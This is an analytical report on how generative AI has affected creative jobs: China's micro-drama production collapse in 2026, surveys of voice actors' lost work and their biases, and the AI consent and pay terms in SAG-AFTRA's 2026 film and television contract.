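Estimates of the industry's employment differ threefold. The China Netcasting Services Association estimated 219,000 direct and 428,000 indirect jobs, according to Ma in *China’s Mini-Drama Film Bases Feel Pressure as Producers Pivot to AI*. 张 and colleagues estimated 690,000 direct and 1.34 million indirect jobs for 2025. Their direct total consists of 450,000 crew members, writers and post-production staff, 32,000 principal actors and 207,000 extras, many of whom worked only occasionally. Together they worked 36.85 million days, or about 53 days each. If a full-time job means 250 days a year, that is 147,000 full-time jobs, fewer than the association's 219,000.

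The indirect figures are less reliable than the direct ones. In both estimates, 张 and colleagues multiplied the direct figures by 1.95, a multiplier from the bottom of the range in studies of other cultural industries, rather than counting the hotel staff and costume renters who earned their living from the crews.

### Empty studios after the New Year holiday

ByteDance released Seedance 2.0 in February 2026, the month of the Lunar New Year. The company also owns Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and Hongguo, a micro-drama app with more than 100 million daily users. Many actors and crews went home for the holiday and found little work when they came back. Some of the clearest figures come from KOCPC's *China’s micro-drama industry faces a harsh winter* (2026), which draws on a video report by the news site Sixth Tone:

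| What the figure measures | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series starting to shoot in Hengdian | First quarter of 2025 | About 75% fewer in the first quarter of 2026 | KOCPC |
| Monthly shoots by Zhoutu, a large Zhengzhou producer | About 200 in 2025 | About 30 | KOCPC |
| Monthly live-action output, as estimated by a Xi'an executive | – | 70–80% lower | Caixin |
| Crews filming at once at a Xi'an studio | 7 or 8 at busy times in 2025 | 2 in March 2026 | Ma |
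| Crews per day at a Zhengzhou studio | More than 12 at its peak in early 2026 | 2 or 3 in March, none on some days in April and May | KOCPC |

The Xi'an studio began offering long-term clients a discount of about 40 per cent. Zhoutu cut its staff from more than 500 to just over 200. 新民周刊 found fewer crews in Hengdian that summer than three years earlier, when the boom was just beginning.

Day rates fell as well. *Out-of-work Chinese actors turn to theme parks as immersive characters* (Chen, 2026) cites figures from the state broadcaster CCTV showing that by July, leading actors' pay had dropped by more than 50 per cent and mid-level actors' by more than 80 per cent on average. Extras' pay had fallen below 100 yuan a day, although the worst-paid extras had earned only 80 yuan before. In *Quiet on set. How AI transformed China’s microdrama scene*, by McCarthy and Jiang, actors in Hengdian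 describe offers of 300 yuan a day for lead roles that once paid thousands.

Actors lost work at different times. Junlin, an actress who spoke to McCarthy and Jiang, was filming about 25 days a month in the spring but worked only seven days in June. The actor Zhang Xiaolei had appeared in roughly 200 micro-dramas in about two years. Barmack writes in *Will Audiences Watch AI Actors?* that Zhang had one booking in 2026 and now sells chilies.

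Two cases link the lost work directly to AI. A company had promised the actor Xu Peng parts in two productions after the holiday, but it then laid off staff, dropped more than half its live-action projects and turned several of the scripts into AI productions, 新民周刊 reports. Wang Benzhi told Ma that he had a job waiting as a production manager until his new employer halted its live-action project and moved entirely to AI. Both are cases of displacement in the strict sense, because the companies kept making series without the people they had planned to hire.

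### What the counts of AI series measure

*AI-generated 'digital human' dramas gain traction in China* (Zhang, 2026) cites figures from the data company DataEye showing that 38 per cent of the top 100 "manju", or comic-style titles, had lifelike AI actors in January 2026, up from 7 per cent a year earlier. This is the best-known figure for AI's takeover of micro-dramas, but it covers only those leading manju. The count predates Seedance 2.0, so it cannot measure that model's effect, but it shows that audiences were already watching synthetic performers.

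Other shares cover different periods and different sets of series:

| Share made with AI | Period in 2026 | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 30% | New Year holiday | Micro-drama views on all platforms |
| More than 95% | January to March | New titles nationwide |
| 64% | April to June | New titles nationwide |
| About 75% | Summer | New titles in one month |
| About 70% | August | Daily top 100 |
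| More than 90% | January to September | New titles nationwide |

The holiday figure comes from GMT8 Press, and both summer figures come from KOCPC. The two quarterly shares are based on China Netcasting Services Association counts in *The rise of AI-generated micro-dramas* (2026). By those counts, live-action releases would have risen from about 6,000 in the first quarter to 86,000 in the second, while studios stood empty.

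The 86,000 series cannot all be new shoots. The association estimates that 36.85 million days of work in 2025 produced about 40,000 series, or roughly 920 days per series. At that rate, 86,000 new series would have taken 79 million days, more than twice the industry's total for 2025. Platforms probably added many old or re-edited series instead. They had done so before. The association's white paper counted more than 140,000 vertical series released between January and August 2025 but attributed the surge mainly to re-edited versions.

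The nine-month share comes from a different body, the Beijing Netcasting Services Association. Global Times' *AI-made micro-dramas boom in China as industry turns to quality* (2026) summarizes the association's report, which gives 490,000 new titles, about 15 times the total for 2025. The live-action titles in the two quarterly counts already equal 19 per cent of that number, so the two associations must define a new title differently. AI series were clearly the large majority, but studio bookings are a better measure of lost live-action work than the number of titles.

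### Cheaper series, mostly without an audience

Wu Qiang, who runs a production company in Xi'an, told Ma that an 80-episode series used to cost more than 400,000 yuan, including over 300,000 for actors. With AI it costs just over 100,000. On these figures, nearly all the saving comes from not hiring actors.

Later estimates are lower. A producer quoted by Caixin said that larger companies in Hangzhou could make a 100-minute AI series for under 20,000 yuan. One firm told McCarthy and Jiang that five people could make 120 minutes of ordinary quality in about a week for 15,000 yuan. Period stories cost more. *Micro-dramas reshape China's film economy* (Zhao, 2026) reports that the producer Fang Liqi puts the cost of an AI costume drama at 200,000 to 300,000 yuan and a modern one at just over 100,000.

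Competition soon lowered prices, so much of the saving went to customers. Tan Chen, a student who founded an AI production team, at first charged 1,000 yuan a minute. He now receives offers as low as 150 yuan a minute, or 18,000 yuan for a two-hour series. If his costs matched the 15,000 yuan the other firm quoted, he would have 3,000 yuan left.

Ordinary AI series with lifelike actors already cost about 1,000 yuan a minute in November 2025, according to the white paper. At that rate, a 100-minute series would have cost about 100,000 yuan, far less than a filmed one. Lower prices alone therefore cannot explain why producers switched in 2026. They probably also needed a model whose output looked good enough.

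Few AI series find a large audience. Douyin added 221,900 of them in the first half of 2026, and 1,055 passed 100 million views, according to DataEye figures in 杨 (2026), *AI短剧半年规模超220亿 产业爆发重塑内容生产逻辑*. These hits were 0.5 per cent of the titles but drew at least a fifth of the 515.7 billion views. The share of hits was even lower among the AI dramas and animated shows available at the end of February, when fewer than 150 of 127,800 had passed 100 million views, according to Lv, Liu and colleagues (2026), *AI Short Drama Boom Could End in Losses for 99% of Newcomers*. The 99 per cent in that title is industry insiders' estimate of the risk for inexperienced companies, not a measured failure rate.

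The low hit rate of AI series does not protect actors, because a producer can make ten of them for the price of one filmed series and needs only one to succeed. The most popular AI series also compete with filmed productions for viewers' limited time. Oksana, an actress whose bookings almost disappeared, told the Australian broadcaster ABC that she is "obsessed" with AI micro-dramas and falls asleep listening to them (*AI micro dramas turn China's entertainment industry on its head*, 2026).

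### New jobs at computers

An AI series still needs people to adapt the script, design the characters and edit the clips. It also needs "card-pullers", who rerun prompts until they get a usable clip. Former animators, cinematographers and VFX artists are among those building AI production systems, according to Sixth Tone's *Inside the Chinese AI Studio Shrinking Short-Drama Crews to One* (2026). The teams are small and shrinking. An animation director told Caixin that one person could now do a job that had needed six just three months earlier. Some college graduates in these jobs earn 5,000 yuan a month before tax, about what a minor lead once earned in five days.

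A rough calculation suggests that AI series provide much less work than the industry did in 2025. Five people working for a week put in 35 days of work on an AI series, compared with about 920 for a filmed one. The association counted 275,000 AI series in the first half of 2026. If each took 35 days, they provided 9.6 million days of work, about half the industry's total for an average half-year of 2025. At a studio in Wuxi, one person finishes a premium series in two to four days. If every series took three days, the total would be 0.8 million days, or 4 per cent of the 2025 half-year average.

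Some of this work did not displace anyone. *AI opens new creative doors, raises new concerns across China's screen industry* (Li and Li, 2026) describes a three-person team whose AI thriller *The Inverse Zone* drew more than a million likes per episode. The team had wanted to make professional drama but could not afford to film it.

### Live action with bigger budgets

Most of the producers and actors who think live performance will survive expect it in fewer, better-funded series. One producer told 新民周刊 that his company still films about five series a month with top actors, spending 1 million to 1.5 million yuan on each series, and uses the profits to support its AI projects. In *Chinese Micro-Drama Stars Reportedly See Pay Cuts of Up to 90%* (Ario, 2026), Tian Jing, who works in live action, predicts that very cheap productions will survive alongside the expensive ones. Caixin found a slight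 recovery since May, but only in premium series and those costing around 200,000 yuan.

Wei Qintao, who oversees quality at Hongguo, called live action "our basic market" and said people had exaggerated the threat from AI. He also said mid-level actors, camera operators, lighting technicians and costume and make-up workers faced uncertainty. Hongguo has an interest in both live-action and AI series, and in reassuring the people who make them.

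Junlin does not believe AI can replace human performance, but she fears for newer actors like herself and told McCarthy and Jiang that "it might be able to replace me."

### How much of the collapse AI caused

The main rival explanation for the industry's contraction is a change in Hongguo's funding. In 2025 the platform invested 2.5 billion yuan and offered contractors 200,000 to 350,000 yuan per title, enough to cover the cost of a series and leave a surplus. Caixin reports that an internal review found the incentives too broad, and that Hongguo cancelled its guarantees to mid-tier live-action contractors in late February 2026. The head of Zhoutu dates the contraction from Hongguo's policy changes in January and February. Fang told Zhao that some companies had collected guarantees and passed the filming to cheaper subcontractors, and that many of them closed early in the year.

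If Hongguo spent all 2.5 billion yuan on such payments, it supported between 7,000 and 12,500 series, or 18 to 31 per cent of the roughly 40,000 new series made in 2025. Losing all of them would not explain falls of 70 to 85 per cent in filming, but other platforms also paid guarantees and may have withdrawn them too.

Falling profits are another possible cause. The producer Hong Bei told Ario that about 80 per cent of projects used to make money but about 80 per cent now lost it, partly because so many inexperienced companies had entered the market. But filming had not yet slowed, at least in Hengdian. The town received more than 2,300 micro-drama crews in the first seven months of 2025, or about 330 a month. The full-year total of 4,016 series implies about 340 a month for the remaining five months.

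The timing of the fall is less clear than most accounts suggest. Hengdian's 75 per cent fall in the first quarter suggests that filming dropped before Seedance 2.0 could have had much effect. If January normally provides a third of the quarter's shoots, a normal January would have limited the fall to two thirds, even with no filming in February and March. But the New Year holiday came earlier in 2025, which makes the quarters hard to compare, and Xu Peng remembers January 2026 as a good month.

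The reported falls are about as large in Zhengzhou, which makes mostly modern stories, as in Hengdian, which makes most of the period ones. One would expect AI to do the most damage to fantasy and period stories, where it replaces expensive sets and effects, and an actress who specializes in such roles told Sixth Tone that she had hardly filmed any in 2026. Either AI was good enough for both modern and period stories, or something else, such as the lost guarantees, hit both.

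Government rules do not explain the collapse well. China's first national regulation for micro-dramas took effect on 1 September, months after the studios emptied, although some producers had been waiting for clearer rules in March. Early platform reviews held back AI series rather than live-action ones. An executive told 新民周刊 that nearly 70 per cent of his company's AI series failed review in March and April, some for excessive violence and others because a character's face had turned into a celebrity's. In November, the broadcasting regulator promised to support live action and asked platforms to have people review all content in full (Jiang, 2026, *China reiterates support for live-action micro-dramas, vows to regulate AI productions*).

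AI probably caused much of the lost work, and the end of the guarantees sped up the change. A producer in Zhengzhou halted filming after the cuts, switched to AI and lost nearly half its staff, Caixin reports. It might have kept filming for a while if it still had the guarantee, and it might have closed or filmed more cheaply if no capable video model had been available. The two causes are also connected, because ByteDance could stop paying for live-action series once AI producers were filling its app. No published data compare producers who kept their guarantees with similar ones who lost them, so nobody can reliably estimate each cause's share.

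### Conditions that other producers share

Micro-dramas suited AI production well. A 90-second episode needs as few as six of Seedance 2.0's 15-second clips, and a phone screen hides faults that a cinema screen would show. Plots follow formulas, so a producer can discard a failed series and start another within days. Lv and colleagues report that producers can judge a series' earnings within two months. About two thirds of the market's revenue in 2025 came from series that viewers watched for free, so most viewers lost only a little time if they tried an unfamiliar AI series and disliked it.

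Workers had little power to slow the change. Most worked from project to project, and the industry seems to have had no standard contracts, common pay guidelines or shared system for settling disputes, since 张 and colleagues recommended all three. ByteDance controlled the video model, a library of novels to adapt, two major platforms and the advertising system. It could change what producers earned and what they paid for AI without negotiating with a studio or a union.

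Online commercials share many of these conditions. They are short, people watch them on phones, advertisers get results within days, and non-union performers often work for a buyout. But a brand risks its reputation with a commercial, while the maker of a failed micro-drama can release another.

Feature films and expensive television series have much less in common with micro-dramas. They take months to make, actors' daily pay is usually a smaller part of the budget, and in Hollywood the unions can strike. The main similarity is that they also depend on a few large buyers. A streaming company that stopped commissioning mid-budget series could cut off work for thousands of people as suddenly as Hongguo did, whether or not it had AI series to replace them.

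## Surveys of voice actors, performers and production workers

Voice actors are often freelancers who record at home for many clients, so much of the evidence on their lost work comes from surveys rather than payroll records.

### What 1,379 voice actors reported

The National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA), an American non-profit that lobbies for laws on AI voices, has sponsored several surveys of the profession since 2022. NAVA collected 1,379 responses for *The State of Voiceover* (2026) between 22 January and 22 February. It found respondents through unpaid social media posts, Facebook groups for voice actors and its own contact list of about 4,000 people.

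NAVA's press release *Nearly 15 percent of Voice Actors Say They Have Lost Jobs* (2026) reports that 21 per cent of respondents, or about 290 people, said they had "knowingly lost work" to AI-generated voices. The figure in the headline is the previous year's result. The release describes the change as a six per cent increase, but it is an increase of six percentage points.

NAVA lists three ways respondents found out they had lost work to synthetic voices. Some heard from the client that a faster and cheaper synthetic voice was replacing them, which is good evidence of displacement. Others lost a client with little or no notice, but the client may have gone out of business or hired someone cheaper. A third group heard a synthetic version of their own voice. That suggests someone cloned the voice, but not that the actor would otherwise have got the job.

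If NAVA had picked its respondents at random, the margin of error would be:

margin = 1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of respondents who gave a particular answer, n is the number of respondents, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95 per cent confidence. With p = 0.21 and n = 1,379, the margin is about 2 percentage points, which gives a range of 19 to 23 per cent.

The rise since 2025 is also too large to be random sampling error. In NAVA's *The State of Voiceover* (2025), nearly 15 per cent of the 1,305 respondents said they had lost work to synthetic voices. The margin of error for the difference between the two years is about 3 percentage points, half the reported rise.

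NAVA did not choose its survey respondents at random. *The State of Voiceover* (2022) argues that the sample was "fairly representative" because the results hardly changed between the 250th response and the 1,291st. But results would also settle if every respondent came from the same unrepresentative group, and more answers from the same Facebook groups mostly show what people in those groups think.

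### Who answers, and what they can know

A simple formula gives the size of the bias if people who have lost work to AI are more likely to respond. Let k be the true share of voice actors who know they have lost work, and let r be how many times as likely they are to respond as everyone else. The survey then finds a share s:

s = r·k / (r·k + 1 − k)

If people who lost work are twice as likely to respond as those who did not, a survey result of 21 per cent corresponds to a true share of about 12 per cent. The bias can also run the other way, because someone who lost most of their work in 2024 may have left both the profession and the Facebook groups.

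The survey figure is too low because the word "knowingly" excludes replacement that actors never learn about. A client that generates a training video has no reason to tell the actors it might have hired. With dubbing, actors may not even learn that there was a job. In TheWrap's *For Voice Actors, the Race Against AI Has Already Begun*, the recording producer Keith Arem estimated that about a quarter of the overseas clients he works with on video game localization expected to lose projects to automation. If a game company never sends the script to a studio, the studio doesn't call any actors, and they don't find out that they lost work.

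| Assumption | Voice actors who have lost work to AI |
|---|---|
| Respondents are typical and know about every loss | 21% |
| Those who know of a loss are twice as likely to respond | 12% |
| Those who know of a loss are half as likely to respond | 35% |
| Respondents are typical, but only half of those affected know | 42% |
| Those who know are twice as likely to respond, and only half of those affected know | 23% |

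All the assumptions in the table are invented but not far-fetched, and they change the result by much more than the 2-point sampling error. In the last row, two large errors almost cancel out. The true figure would also be lower if some respondents guessed wrong about why a client disappeared. If a fifth of those who said yes were mistaken, 21 per cent would become 17.

The change between the two years is somewhat more reliable than either year's figure, because NAVA recruited people in much the same way both times. But if the response rate of people who knew of a loss rose by half relative to everyone else's, that alone would raise the share from 15 to 21 per cent. Voice actors may also have got better at recognizing synthetic speech, which would raise the share who know of a loss without any new losses.

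### One lost job or a lost living

"Lost work" can mean anything from one cancelled booking to a whole career. Suppose the 21 per cent normally get as many jobs per person as other voice actors. Voice actors as a group would have lost about 0.4 per cent of their jobs if each of the 21 per cent lost one job in fifty, and more than 10 per cent if each lost half.

NAVA's press release mentions no time limit, so someone who lost a client in 2023 could still say yes in 2026. BriefGlance's *Voices of Concern* (2026), an account of NAVA's campaign in Washington, describes the same 21 per cent as losing work "in the past year" and gives 14 per cent for the year before. If the figures are cumulative, perhaps 6 or 7 per cent of voice actors lost work to AI for the first time during the past year, but if each figure covers a single year, three times as many lost some work in that period.

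Other outlets have changed the meaning of the figure. The Chinese games site 3DM put "21% of practitioners already unemployed" in the headline of *AI正在抢走配音演员的饭碗！曝21%从业者已失业* (2026). 3DM also reports that more than 2 million people worldwide work as professional voice actors. Together, the two numbers would mean more than 420,000 unemployed people, a conclusion that 290 responses to an American association's survey cannot support.

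### British incomes and Australian concerns

*State of the Industry Report 2025*, by the Voiceovers Team at a British booking service, presents a survey of voice artists who subscribe to the service. About 65 per cent reported lower income, including 36 per cent who reported "significantly" lower income. Nearly 25 per cent reported earning more, and 10 per cent about the same. The report does not give the number of respondents.

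| Survey | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NAVA, 2025 | They had lost work to synthetic voices | Nearly 15% |
| NAVA, 2026 | They had knowingly lost work to AI-generated voices | 21% |
| *State of the Industry Report 2025* | Their income had fallen, for any reason | 65% |
| NAVA, 2025 | They were open to an ethically made synthetic version of their voice | 60% |
| *State of the Industry Report 2025* | They would consider voice cloning with proper controls | 38% |
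| *State of the Industry Report 2025* | They wanted to stay clear of voice cloning | 28% |

The question behind the 65 per cent figure did not mention AI, so the figure doesn't show that AI did three times as much damage in Britain. Some respondents wrote that the industry's problems were "not solely AI related", and also blamed formulaic delivery and a market with too many voices. But a question about income does pick up hidden replacement, because actors can report that they earned less without knowing why.

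British incomes also improved while NAVA's figure got worse. In the previous British survey, close to three quarters of respondents reported a fall and only 13 per cent a rise. The departure of the worst-off probably doesn't explain most of the improvement, unless many more people left than had planned to. Seven per cent had said they intended to give up or wind down voice work. If 75 of 100 subscribers had falling incomes and 7 of those 75 left, the share with falling incomes would drop only to 73 per cent.

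The Voiceovers Team suggests that marketing helps. Among people who spent more than eight hours a month on it, 36 per cent had stable or rising incomes, compared with 30 per cent of those who spent less than one hour. That gap is small, and people who are doing well may have more money and enthusiasm for marketing. The share of respondents who earn more than 95 per cent of their income from voice work fell from about 40 per cent to 30 per cent in two years.

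Attitudes to cloning are even harder to compare across countries. NAVA (2025) reported that 60 per cent would be open to a synthetic version of their voice "created ethically", a condition each respondent could define differently. The British respondents seem to have chosen from several positions, including avoiding the technology altogether, which usually spreads the answers out. The change within the British survey is more informative. The share who wanted to avoid cloning rose from 13 to 28 per cent in a year, and interest in it as easy passive income fell from about 10 per cent to 3.

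The introduction to a survey can influence who completes it. In the introduction to its survey *Voice Actors & AI* (2026), the Australian Association of Voice Actors (AAVA) tells people that their answers will help it inform the government of the industry's "genuine concerns". That is a legitimate aim for a trade association, but voice actors who have no concerns, or who earn money from a clone of their voice, have little reason to continue.

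### Lower rates, refused contracts and missing orders

*AI“偷”走我的声音* (赖 and 张, 2026), a report for the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, describes Shen Anyu, a voice actor in Shanghai who still works long days. He began narrating short videos around 2020 for 2 or 3 yuan per hundred characters, and his rate rose to about 10 yuan as he gained clients. In November 2023 a friend sent him a film summary that he had never recorded, narrated in what sounded like his voice. He belongs to a chat group of more than 400 voice actors who face the same problem.

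Shen's income has since fallen to about 20 per cent of its peak, although he still works more than ten hours a day, down from twelve (新浪网, *32岁上海配音员沈安宇日工作12小时，收入却缩水80%，AI时代配音从业者该何去何从？*, 2026). His hourly pay has therefore dropped by about three quarters. A yes-or-no question about lost work would put him in the same category as someone who lost a single booking, and a count of people working in the trade would show no change.

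Some German dubbing actors have lost roles in disputes over AI clauses rather than to software. TV-Media's *Ärger mit Netflix* reports that Natascha Geisler was the German voice of Jennifer Lopez until she refused to sign an AI clause. *Netflix schafft sich ab* (Peters, 2026) describes how Netflix changed the German voices in *Lupin* and *The Diplomat* in a dispute over a clause on AI training. If another human takes over such a role, the number of jobs stays the same, but one actor loses a steady source of income and viewers lose a voice they associate with a particular star.

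The dispute would also distort any survey taken in Germany this year, because actors who boycott Netflix have less work and might reasonably say that AI is the reason. In *Schafft KI Synchronsprecher ab?*, published by Stuttgarter Zeitung in August, industry representatives explain why the time for AI dubbing has not yet come and how quickly that could change. Amazon's removal of *Deadly Patient* supports the view that the time has not yet come. The film had what Leclere (2026), in *KI-Einsatz im Streaming*, calls a mercilessly bad AI dub. Removing it gave German actors no work unless somebody then paid for a human dub.

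The actor who voices Deadpool in Hindi and dubs several southern Indian stars said in *AI Has a Voice. Artists Are Losing Theirs* (Duggal, 2026) that almost every job once needed a human. Many projects now use AI voices, he said, because they are cheaper and faster, not because they sound better. An actor with that many famous roles can presumably stay busy even as the market shrinks. *Artificial Intelligence Is Replacing Voice Artists in India*, published by The Hollywood Reporter India, reports that technology companies often approach Indian artists without explaining how they will use a recording, so some artists may have unknowingly helped build the AI voices they now compete with.

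The Brazilian dubbing actor Fábio Azevedo also fears losing his work to new AI voices, although his own voice served as training material, 3DM reports. The article also mentions a decline in total dubbing orders and a worry among professionals that synthetic speech will erase countries' distinctive dubbing styles. A questionnaire about individual losses cannot measure the loss of these styles. If ten studios in São Paulo all started using the same few synthetic voices, Brazilian viewers would notice the change long before it appeared in job counts.

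These accounts are more specific than the reporting of a year earlier. The OECD classified a news story about protests by dubbing actors in July 2025 as a "hazard" rather than an "incident" because the story documented no job displacement (OECD's *Voice Actors Warn of AI Threat to Dubbing Industry and Demand Safeguards* (2025)). But journalists look for people with losses to describe, so a handful of interviews cannot show how common such losses are.

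### The first jobs to go

People who disagree about the future of voice acting mostly agree that AI is most likely to replace simple, cheap work. NAVA's president, Tim Friedlander, expects "very entry level parts of this industry" to go to AI, such as compliance training, onboarding videos and instructional material. He told Fox (2026), in *NAVA President Tim Friedlander on the Future of Voice Acting*, that acting that depends on emotion is much harder to replace.

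AAVA's *Generative-AI & the Australian Arts* (2026), a submission to a government review, states that many jobs in regional radio, internal corporate videos, e-learning and telephone hold messages have already gone, and that jobs in expensive advertising for large brands are now disappearing too. The submission gives no numbers, and AAVA wrote it to push for labeling rules and limits on subsidies for AI productions.

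In *Top Australian voice agency demonstrates quality human voice overs are superior* (2026), EM Voices, which represents established Australian voice actors, agrees that AI has had some impact on low-quality work but insists that its own artists, at the top of the market, are unaffected. The agency has a commercial incentive to tell advertisers that software can't replace the actors it represents. Friedlander has a similar incentive to say that "people are not buying this technology", and his claim is hard to reconcile with the rise in his own association's survey.

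Losing low-paid jobs also hurts people who would have learned the trade through them. AAVA points out that many successful Australian voice artists learned their craft on regional radio and hold messages. Translators and adapters can enter dubbing in a similar way. In an August interview on the blog of AVÜ, a German association of film translators, Katrin Posse recalls that she had no training when she started in 2013. A Cologne studio had ordered voice-over scripts for whole documentary series at short notice, so an experienced colleague put together a team of people she knew. The colleague strictly edited Posse's first two or three scripts. Posse began writing scripts for lip-synced dubbing in 2022.

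Her career shows why such orders matter, though not that they have disappeared. A studio may get acceptable scripts by having software draft the documentary translations and an experienced translator correct them, but it then no longer needs a beginner. Surveys of lost work miss that beginner because she isn't on NAVA's contact list or in a Facebook group for professionals, and she has not yet had any clients to lose.

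Some people have gained, including the quarter of British respondents with higher incomes. *A voiceover artist earns nearly $5K a month renting her voice* (Royle, 2026) describes a woman whom AI companies pay nearly $5,000 a month after one day of recording. NAVA's questionnaire also includes a question about how much people's synthetic voices earned in 2025. One high earner is weak evidence of what a typical voice clone earns, and a popular clone may take work from many other actors.

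### People whom these surveys leave out

NAVA, AAVA and the British booking service surveyed people who do voice work, usually in English. The surveys provide no direct evidence about background actors, motion-capture performers, rotoscope artists, animators or dialogue adapters. Even for dubbing actors they are a poor guide, because corporate narration and radio advertising make up a large part of voice work in English-speaking countries, while dubbing matters far more in Germany or Brazil.

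For some of the other workers, managers have answered survey questions in their place, as in the CVL Economics forecast. But a compositor could report changes that a manager might not notice. For example, a shot that once took five paid days might now take two, while the film's deadline stays the same.

Advertising crews work in even more trades. In its submission, AAVA lists more than fifty jobs and services on an Australian television commercial, from director to caterer and set nurse, and argues that all of them lose work when an advertiser generates the commercial instead of filming it. That is overstated, since Coca-Cola's generated Christmas campaign still needed about 100 people. Caterers and drivers do lose a day's work, but they belong to no association of creative workers and may never learn that the agency considered a shoot.

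Child actors cannot easily speak for themselves either. Knapp (2026) reports in *UK Agents and Actors Rally Against AI Clauses in Contracts* that more than 900 people in Britain signed an open letter in June against AI clauses in child voice actors' contracts. The signatures show strong opposition among adults, but not how many children have been offered such contracts or what happened to those whose parents refused.

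## Consent and pay in union contracts

In June 2026, members of the American performers' union SAG-AFTRA ratified a film and television agreement with the Hollywood studios that runs until 30 June 2030. AI clauses in such agreements are evidence of what both sides expect the software to do, because neither side is likely to give up money or freedom over a technique it considers useless. However, a union may also ask for protection against things that never happen.

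### Scans, scripts and strikes

Under the 2026 terms, a producer needs an "articulable business reason" to ask an actor or extra for a scan. The Association of Talent Agents says the producer doesn't have to disclose the reason automatically, so a performer who wants to know it presumably has to ask. Almost any plan to enlarge a crowd or add a stunt would probably qualify, but the clause should still discourage producers from scanning everyone just in case.

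The agreement builds on the 2023 rules, which require consent to specific uses and payment for the days a principal performer would otherwise have worked. Performers want specific consent because with blanket consent they would sign a single permission for future uses that nobody has described to them.

The 2026 terms cover both scans and copies made from the film's own footage, which suggests that the union expected studios to make such copies.

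Some digital replicas are made before a production begins, such as one an actress has had made of herself. Pay for their use was previously negotiable. The producer now owes her at least the day rate, currently $1,283, plus residuals if the same performance in person would have earned them.

Producers can still alter a performance digitally without new consent, as long as the result stays within the scene as it was "scripted, performed and/or recorded". Suppose the sister in the invented railway film accuses her brother of selling the house, and a month later a writer adds a line in which she confesses to theft. A producer could once have cited the new script to justify the change. Now a script counts only if the actress received it by the last day she performed the scene.

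The previous contract also let producers use an actor's replica to dub a performance into another language without asking the actor. The new one requires consent, but only for productions that start filming on or after 1 July 2027. Films that start earlier come under the old rule, even if their dubbed versions are released after that date. The delay suggests that the studios wanted to keep this freedom for another year.

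During a strike, producers may not use a replica when they need consent for it and the performer could refuse to work. This rule makes sense only if at least one side thought a replica could fill in for a striking actor.

A producer that sells a replica's files remains responsible for how the buyer uses them unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer accepts the same rules in writing. The union has 21 days to respond to a proposed sale.

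### One stunt from notice to arbitration

The agreement's test for synthetic performers is harder to apply. Producers declare that they do not intend to use one in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. They have to show this value compared with both a live actor and a digital replica.

Suppose the director of the railway film adds a stranger who jumps onto the track to save the brother and is hit by the train. The producer has hired nobody for the part and wants to generate the man with AI. He has no lines, and his face resembles nobody in particular, so he meets the definition of a synthetic performer.

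The producer has to notify the union and then bargain over the role. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told TheWrap that he expects negotiation and any arbitration to take about a month in total. If the scene has to be ready for a June shoot, the producer should give notice by early May.

In the negotiation, the producer argues that nobody can safely be hit by a train. Crabtree-Ireland said the union would answer such an argument by asking why a replica of a union member couldn't do the job. The producer could scan a stunt performer, with consent and pay, then record the jump in a studio and animate the impact.

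The producer might reply that generating the character is cheaper, but that would probably not be enough, because the synthetic performer has to add value to the film rather than to its budget. A cleverer argument is that the money saved would pay for another scene, much as Netflix told shareholders that AI had made some sequences possible. A synthetic performer would be easier to justify if the character were an artificial being, as in an example Crabtree-Ireland gave.

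The simplest settlement is to hire the stunt performer. Two days at the union minimum cost $2,566, which is probably less than a production would lose by waiting a month for a decision. If the two sides can't agree and the producer goes ahead anyway, the union can take the case to an arbitrator and seek damages, which may exceed what a human would have earned in the role.

### Why the studios refused the "Tilly tax"

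Before the talks, many people expected SAG-AFTRA to propose a simpler rule. A producer who used a synthetic performer would pay into a fund whatever a union member would have earned in the role. This idea, known as the "Tilly tax" after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood, would have eliminated the saving on actors' pay.

Two studio sources told TheWrap that the studios would not consider a tax on synthetic performers, because their use of them was still hypothetical. Yet a studio that was sure it would never use one would lose nothing by agreeing to the tax. The studios may have wanted to keep the option of using them, or feared that other unions would demand similar payments for other kinds of automation.

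The lack of real cases also helps explain why the agreement does not define "significant additional value". Ivy Kagen Bierman, an entertainment lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, told TheWrap that the process lets both sides discuss actual projects as the technology develops and make the rule more specific in the next contract if necessary. Leaving the term undefined also let both sides sign without agreeing on what it means.

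Crabtree-Ireland considers the vagueness useful because a company that uses a synthetic performer risks losing in arbitration. "That uncertainty is itself a deterrent", he said. RedShark News' *No more strikes?* (2026) reports that critics within the union consider the standard too vague to hold and expect the studios to test its limits.

A rough formula shows when the threat of damages works. Let W be the pay that a producer avoids by not hiring a performer, q the chance that the union wins a claim, and D the damages. Ignoring legal fees and delays, a producer who breaks the rule gains on average if:

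W > q · D

If the union has a one in four chance of winning, damages must be at least four times the avoided pay to remove the gain from not paying. For the two-day stunt, that is $10,264. Larger roles require larger damages. The agreement's new type of contract for half-hour series guarantees an actor at least $19,846 an episode, or $198,460 for ten episodes, so the damages would have to reach about $794,000.

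A month's delay strongly discourages generating a single stunt but matters little for a role that lasts ten episodes. The process may therefore work best against the uses that take the least work from actors. However, a synthetic actor in a regular role would be much harder to hide from the union.

The union also gave up the option to strike over AI until 2030, as RedShark News points out. SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) explains that the studios proposed a four-year term, instead of the usual three, for stability, and that the union accepted only after the studios made it worthwhile. Four years is a long time in AI video, where Seedance 2.0 fell from first to sixth place in Arena's ranking in about seven months.

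Members approved the deal by 91.42 per cent on a turnout of 19.25 per cent, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*, so about 18 per cent of eligible members voted for it. The result is weak evidence of how many members trust the AI terms, because those who didn't vote may have been content, indifferent or resigned, and the vote also covered pay and a merger of two pension plans.

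### A price in commercials, a line rate in games

Advertisers had already accepted a version of the payment that the studios refused. The union's commercials contract took effect in April 2025, and its terms appear in a summary by SAG-AFTRA (2025):

| Subject | Film and television, 2026 | Commercials, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum pay for a replica's performance | Pay for the days a principal would have worked, or the day rate if the replica already existed | 1.5 session fees, plus use and holding fees |
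| Condition for using a synthetic performer | It must bring "significant additional value" | Saving money on performers must not be a main or material reason |
| Payment for a synthetic performer | Open to bargaining | A set payment to benefit funds if a human also appears on camera, otherwise open to bargaining |
| Remedy for breaking the rule on synthetic performers | Damages that may exceed a performer's pay | What a performer would have earned, paid to benefit funds |
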